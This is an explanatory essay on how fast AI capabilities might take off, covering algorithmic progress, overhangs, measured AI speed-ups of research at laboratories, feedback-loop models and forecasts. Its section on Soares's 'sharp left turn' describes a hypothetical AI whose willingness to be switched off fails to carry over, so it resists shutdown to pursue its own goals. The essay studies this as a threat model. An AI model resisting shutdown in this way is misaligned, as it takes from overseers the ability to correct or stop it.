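Hanson argued against a secret sauce by citing research on innovation in economies and in nature, which finds that most progress comes from many small gains. The record of language models looks similar at first sight. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months.

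But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of that gain to just two discoveries, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Byrnes uses their results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to estimate how much other changes have improved the core learning algorithm since 2018. He attributes a gain of up to 3 times to networks that activate only some of their parts, less than 1.5 times to five other changes combined, and perhaps 2 times to various further tricks. Multiplied together, these give a gain of at most about ninefold in eight years.

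He checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, or about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the gain might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (more efficient code) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual numbers are guesses, but they show how costs can fall a long way without much change in the learning algorithm.

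MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests faster progress. It compared models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the training computation needed to catch up with earlier models fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This includes gains from further training after a model has learned from text. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computation to make up for weak algorithms, so later models could match them with less computation without any great discovery. The commenter expected that leaving out those two models would bring the estimate back to about the older figures.

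The Transformer is the best recent example of a large breakthrough, and it did not cause a sudden takeoff. Researchers introduced it in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-4 nearly six years later, after developers had built much larger machines and learned how to use them. A big insight can therefore have gradual effects if it needs resources that don't yet exist. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3, a larger version of GPT-2, was some evidence for the rival view, associated with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, that scale matters more than missing insights.

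Byrnes instead thinks the small gains since 2018 suggest that once people have a good approach, they quickly get close to the best it can do with the data and hardware available. If so, a new approach would also mature quickly. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and one case can hardly settle the question. Several other designs now perform about as well as the Transformer but not much better, which could mean either that little remains to discover or that they all share the same limitation.

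### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused resources or abilities that becomes useful when somebody supplies a missing ingredient. Suppose an AI is only as capable as its weakest essential skill, and all its essential skills but one reach human level this year and then improve tenfold every year. If developers add the missing skill now and it keeps pace with the rest, the AI's overall ability reaches 10 times human level in one year, 100 times in two and 1,000 times in three. If they add it three years later, already as advanced as the others, overall ability jumps from below human level to 1,000 times human level.

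The AI reaches the higher level on the same date in both cases, but in the second, nobody has had three years to get used to AI that is only somewhat better than people. A later discovery can therefore make takeoff faster without making superintelligence arrive sooner. The jump would be smaller if the missing skill started at human level and had to improve.

Chips can build up in the same way. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the hardware available in five years could run almost 100 times as many copies of a newly discovered AI as today's hardware could. Byrnes also expects a "neuroscience overhang". Once somebody understands roughly how the brain learns, about 100,000 existing papers could help fill in the details.

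In Anthropic's tests, Claude was much better at speeding up code than at choosing the next step in research. If a new algorithm suddenly gave it excellent judgement, Claude could combine that judgement with the skills it already had.

An overhang is smaller when partial substitutes already provide some of the missing ingredient's benefit, because the ingredient then adds less when it arrives. For example, a model that can't permanently remember what it learns can keep notes, and a company can use people's judgement where the model's is poor. These substitutes work best for skills that people can supply quickly, but a few hundred researchers can't supply judgement quickly enough for a million fast copies of a model.

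### Soares's sharp left turn

People often discuss a sudden jump in AI ability together with a sudden failure of alignment. Nate Soares called the combination a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some laboratory will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, so that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising each one. He expects its alignment to extend less far.

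Soares imagines a company called OpenMind, which trains its AI in many video games. The company teaches the AI to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to give good answers to moral questions. This training works well until the AI becomes much more generally capable. Its accurate reasoning then carries over to new situations, but its willingness to be switched off does not, because being switched off would stop it from achieving whatever it now wants.

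He expects this difference because many kinds of training reward the same accurate ways of thinking, since mistakes lead to failure whatever an AI's goal is. No similar pressure makes all these kinds of training produce the goal the AI's makers intended. His main example is evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants. When people became able to reason about this, they didn't adopt leaving more descendants as their goal, and they invented condoms.

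The argument for a sharp left turn does not depend on a secret sauce. A very large language model could become broadly capable through several years of ordinary training on a million chips, and its goals could still fail to carry over. Soares thinks that good reasoning has a simple logical structure, which resembles the claim that intelligence has a simple core, but his argument doesn't require that present AI lack that core or that the core run on a few chips. It doesn't require recursive self-improvement either. He notes that people outperform other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

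A secret sauce would not guarantee a sharp left turn either. A laboratory might discover an extremely efficient learning algorithm and know how to give it lasting goals. Takeoff could then be very fast, and the AI could stay aligned throughout. Byrnes expects both a very efficient algorithm and a serious alignment failure, but he needs a separate argument for each.

Even if skill and goal-seeking share a structure, they need not appear at the same time. A commenter on Soares's post compared the argument to someone predicting, before the industrial revolution, that people who learned to produce enormous amounts of energy would soon produce enormous amounts of matter. Matter and energy are equivalent, but making even a small amount of matter takes a huge amount of energy. Similarly, an AI could become superhuman at science long before it pursued its own goals consistently enough to resist being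 switched off.

The generalisation matters more for the speed of takeoff than the failure of alignment does. An AI that could master new fields without special training would need much less data from each. That would weaken Reed's argument, which relies on most jobs lacking recorded examples.

### Chimpanzees, humans and culture

The evolutionary argument for a secret sauce is that humans and chimpanzees separated fairly recently, yet only humans went to the Moon, so perhaps evolution added one important thing to an ape's brain. Soares points out that on measures such as speed, altitude and the weight of cargo carried, the trend among animals bends sharply upwards with humans.

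In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope offered another explanation. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, so a species without much culture can accumulate knowledge only through its genes. Pope conservatively supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, in which evolution makes only one. If culture passes on just a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge still accumulates about 100,000 times faster than it does through genes.

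Pope thinks that humans advanced so quickly because culture stopped this enormous waste of learning. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computation into one long training run and each new model learns from text that people and earlier models have produced. AI therefore has no similar waste to eliminate, so he thinks the human example is no evidence that AI will make a similar leap.

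History supports part of this, since people with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed. The brain alone did not produce rapid progress. But access to culture isn't enough either. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to talk. A commenter also pointed out that many animals learn from their parents. If passing on knowledge were enough, other species should have built civilisations too. Something about human brains must have let culture keep growing, whether a new algorithm, larger size, more cooperation or several of these.

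In his reply to Pope, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes argues that lasting intellectual progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Pope's account concentrates on how well humans transmit ideas, which language models also do well. Byrnes thinks selection and open-ended accumulation matter as much. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can often tell whether an idea makes sense without an experiment or a computer.

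Pope allows that AI could still take off quickly, either by doing AI research or by improving its own training data. He expects new knowledge in other fields to depend heavily on new data from those fields. Byrnes objects that scientists need good judgement to choose which data to collect and to interpret them, and that some learn far more than others from the same number of measurements. If AI acquired that judgement suddenly, its progress could speed up even without a reserve like the one Pope describes.

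### What the advances of 2025 and 2026 change

In early 2025 Byrnes wrote in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. Later that year he explained why nobody had found the secret sauce by comparing it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody had proved the hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, but he thought the proof might turn out to be simple.

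On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, which passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

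This supports one part of Byrnes's analogy, since a problem that had resisted everyone for 167 years was solved quite suddenly. But the solution was complicated, although a shorter proof may exist. The proof also fits badly with his expectation that language models would remain research tools like search engines and programming software. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which a search engine doesn't do.

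An earlier result shows that people can sometimes understand such proofs. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had managed to understand an AI's proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

In mathematics, though, Lean can select which ideas to keep. The proofs are strong evidence that current methods can generate and accumulate ideas with such help, but much weaker evidence that AI can judge for itself which ideas are good.

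Critics of current methods now put more weight on continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models don't have this ability. If a user explains something in one conversation, the model normally doesn't retain it for the next.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read while it works. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The subject's concepts build on one another, and a model with fixed parameters has only a limited number of processing steps to make sense of them before it writes each word. A human student could study the same books for months, and her brain would change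 as she learned.

One participant in the discussion replied that a model can get around this limit by writing down its conclusions and rereading them. Byrnes answered that the notes would be as unintelligible to the model as the textbook. But training might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own way of processing text, and to try again when one fails. The participant also doubted that AI research needs so much new understanding, since models already know the main concepts of computer science and machine learning. If so, an AI could automate the search for better algorithms without learning as people do.

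Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The closest result is probably from talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, which could write very simple Python programs after seeing a few examples. That shows some ability to use unfamiliar ideas, but writing such programs is much easier than learning a whole branch of mathematics.

Developers are also working on ways to change a model's parameters as it learns. In February 2026, Sakana AI described a system that reads a document and immediately generates a small update to a language model's parameters, without the usual further training. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning, which he defines as the open-ended growth of understanding, not just the storage of new information. Still, the system suggests that if continual learning is the missing ingredient, developers might add it to language models in stages instead of discovering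 it all at once.

The claim that present AI lacks the core of intelligence is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, at least for work that a computer can check. The other two claims have changed less. People still learn from far less text than language models do, so learning algorithms much better than today's probably exist, even if AI reaches human level without them.

In that case, AIs doing research might find the secret sauce. Byrnes doubts that language models could do this, but he says it would make little difference to what followed. It would affect the limits on takeoff, though. Human-level AI built with current methods would need many chips, and the shortage of chips would slow its research at first. If that research then produced an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, the same chips could run far more AI researchers, and the overhang would be larger than if people had found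 the algorithm earlier.

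## Measured speed-ups and forecasts

AI already does a large part of AI research, so arguments about its effects no longer have to rest entirely on theory. Laboratories have published figures on how much work AI does for them, and an outside evaluator has tried to measure how much faster one laboratory's AI improves as a result. AI can do plenty of extra work and still add little to the pace of improvement if it doesn't speed up whatever holds research back.

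### How much work AI does

In March 2026, AI did 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. By August it did 26 per cent, according to GovAI. These figures measure how much work people delegate. If the delegated work took no human time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller if staff delegate mostly unimportant work.

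Two data points are also a poor basis for a forecast. If the share rose by another 25 percentage points in the next five months, it would reach 51 per cent in January 2027. If instead the ratio of delegated to other work kept growing at the same rate, the share would reach 92 per cent.

OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents for its own staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The figure measures an input to research. Since no share can exceed 100 per cent, the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would mean something very different from a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent, but Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much laboratories spend on running coding agents for their staff.

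In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as measures such as the amount of code, because research has many possible bottlenecks. OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show that the agents' performance varies widely by task. The agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed three quarters of complex programming tasks related to running models.

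At Anthropic, the number of lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) calculated what this could mean for research as a whole. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic formula gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

times as much research. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of the new lines were padding, the gain would be 4^0.5, or 2.

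### What staff believe

In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview increased their productivity roughly fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed out that people answer such questions inaccurately. For example, someone who uses AI to make a chart in an hour instead of a full working day may report an eightfold gain, even if she would not have made the chart without AI. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

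Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR compares how long developers take on tasks with and without AI. By February 2026, it found that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. Developers who run several agents at once also can't reliably say how long each task took. Trials therefore probably underestimate the gain, while surveys probably overestimate it, and the true gain could be anywhere in a wide range between them.

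### Time horizons and other benchmarks

Benchmarks test what an AI can do, which avoids the problem of asking people. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, if the answers were easy to check.

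A constant doubling time, however short, means steady exponential growth. The evidence of acceleration is that the doubling time has fallen below the seven months measured for 2019 to 2025. But laboratories could have shortened it by using more chips, or by training more on the kinds of tasks METR measures, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

Progress on other kinds of task is less clear. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that depends more on judgement. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

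### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The closest thing to a direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

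The public report centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

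METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Progress was 1.9 times its old pace, and if their guess is right, it would have been about 1.2 times without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

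Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document.

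Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that a twofold acceleration requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. The reasoning in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes as follows:

1. Growth in computing power supplies part of AI progress and hasn't sped up. Algorithms must therefore improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
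2. Algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the gain needed by now is larger, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. But the second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double research output, so algorithms could not improve three times as fast. If Cotra's higher figure is right, a shortage of chips for experiments has been less of an obstacle than many sceptics expected. METR's lower figure of 1.4 does not support this conclusion, because if algorithms supply half of progress, they would need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which is possible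 even with an elasticity of 0.5.

### The 15 per cent threshold

An acceleration caused by AI might still depend on a growing supply of chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues, writing before METR published its findings, estimated whether AI's help was strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without them. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms

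If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

For the first quantity, they assume that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort triple each year. The return to research is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the third, they use Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. A doubling then adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. The loop sustains itself if each point adds at least

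1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added

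ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent. The loop strength is then 0.56, so each doubling in efficiency leads to just over half of another. One initial doubling would lead to a total of about 2.3 before the effect died away. A loop too weak to sustain itself can thus still more than double the progress that comes from other sources, and there is no contradiction between this result and METR's.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the result is:

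| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| AI has only doubled research effort | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |

The tenfold figure, a published estimate from 2026, counts improvements to every stage of making a model and is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The 1.5-fold figure is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small training runs, and may be more relevant to a laboratory that can't get more chips. Research effort may well have grown more than threefold, because the calculation leaves out the recent surge in computing for coding agents. The fourfold gain applies to the staff's own work, so if experiments matter as much as labour,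 it only doubles research effort.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. Staff estimates have since risen from about 4 times to about 12 times. If the index rose by less than seven points over that period, each point added more than 15 per cent on average, even if staff exaggerated by the same factor both times. However, the two estimates come from different surveys, one of them informal, and experiments would again reduce the effect on research as a whole.

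### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the same model but is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply only about 1.8 times. If Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers are right, a loop as weak as Naam estimates would mean that AI had made research just 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025. The size of this gain is therefore one of the main things the two sides need to settle.

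Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Rising costs are a good reason to expect progress to depend on investment, but the loop could still be strong because the same money may soon buy far more AI research than human research.

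In September, Naam also argued that progress showed no sign of acceleration. METR's investigation has since weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic. His point about short tasks has held up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents can do, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents can do.

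If AI improved at the same rate on real work as on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would put real work five doublings behind, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the trend continues, benchmarks will become a worse and worse guide to when AI can take over research.

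### Preparing before anyone knows

In a September paper, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion without waiting for this dispute to end. They say automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. According to Stan, they also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. They consider the evidence preliminary and do not claim that an explosion is certain.

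GovAI's summary recommends that governments put auditors inside leading companies and require the companies to report how much research they have automated, how fast their AI is improving and how they divide their spending. It also recommends that governments be able to shut down dangerous experiments, require companies to do automated research on isolated networks, and have emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological threats and sudden job losses.

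The case for preparing holds even if Naam is probably right, as long as he could be wrong. Preparations would be partly wasted if no explosion came, but most would be useless if they began after one was over. Some would impose very little burden in the meantime. For example, a speed limit well above today's pace would never take effect if the loop stayed weak. The reporting rules would also help settle the dispute, because they would provide the kind of spending data that Cunningham and colleagues need.

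### Forecasts

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to forecast takeoff speed from assumptions about computing power. Two years later, for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, to estimate the chance that effective compute would start to grow three times as fast by 2029. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, it would then grow a thousandfold a year.

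Anthropic's Jack Clark made a more confident forecast in May 2026. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, and defended the prediction in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Later that month Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on explosive economic growth, gave a more cautious view in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

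| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Davidson | AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years or less | 50% |
| August 2025 | METR's experts | Effective compute starts growing three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| August 2025 | METR's superforecasters | Same event | 8% |
| May 2026 | Clark | An AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 | 60% |
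| November 2026 | Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Expected, no figure given |
| November 2026 | Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation by 2040 | 50% |

The forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they concern different events. An AI could build its successor in 2028, as Clark expects, even if effective compute did not grow three times as fast. Tadepalli's 49 per cent and Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent are estimates of what would happen under certain assumptions about automation, not of when it would happen.

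Much of the disagreement is about resources. In Davidson's model, the main input is effective compute, so the length of takeoff depends heavily on how fast laboratories can get chips and improve algorithms. Naam emphasises that each further gain requires more money and computing power than the last. Erdil puts more weight on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 article he co-wrote among those arguing that a lack of good data could hold AI back.

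Patel thinks AI research produces its own data, because a laboratory can check the results and let an AI practise thousands of times. He compares it to mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also says that AI already works about ten times as fast as people. However, checking a proof takes few chips, while testing a new way to train a large model can take thousands of chips for weeks. The comparison with mathematics works best if small experiments are enough to teach an AI which ideas will succeed at full scale.

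The forecasters' record gives some reason to take the faster predictions seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. It also reports Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

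But forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, when one model had reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

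### Smith's doubts about the debate

The economist Noah Smith, whose blog published Naam's September essay, takes no side on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but he doubts that discussions of AI safety should focus on it. In a preface to the essay, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be far better than people in most or all others. He said the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens.

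In another essay on his blog, Noahpinion, Smith considers whether intelligence has diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement eventually matters less. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

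Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if they are right, because it has other advantages. Its owner can run more copies by building more data centres. It can also learn from sensors all over a factory, and perhaps reproduce skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss, for example, relies on countless small tricks spread among its employees to make extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. AI might also find patterns in nature that are too complicated for people to understand but regular enough to use.

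Smith doubts that the debate matters much. That view is convincing for somebody planning for 2040, but less so for a government that would need two years to pass a law after human-level AI appeared. The law would come too late for a one-year takeoff, but could still affect most of a ten-year one.
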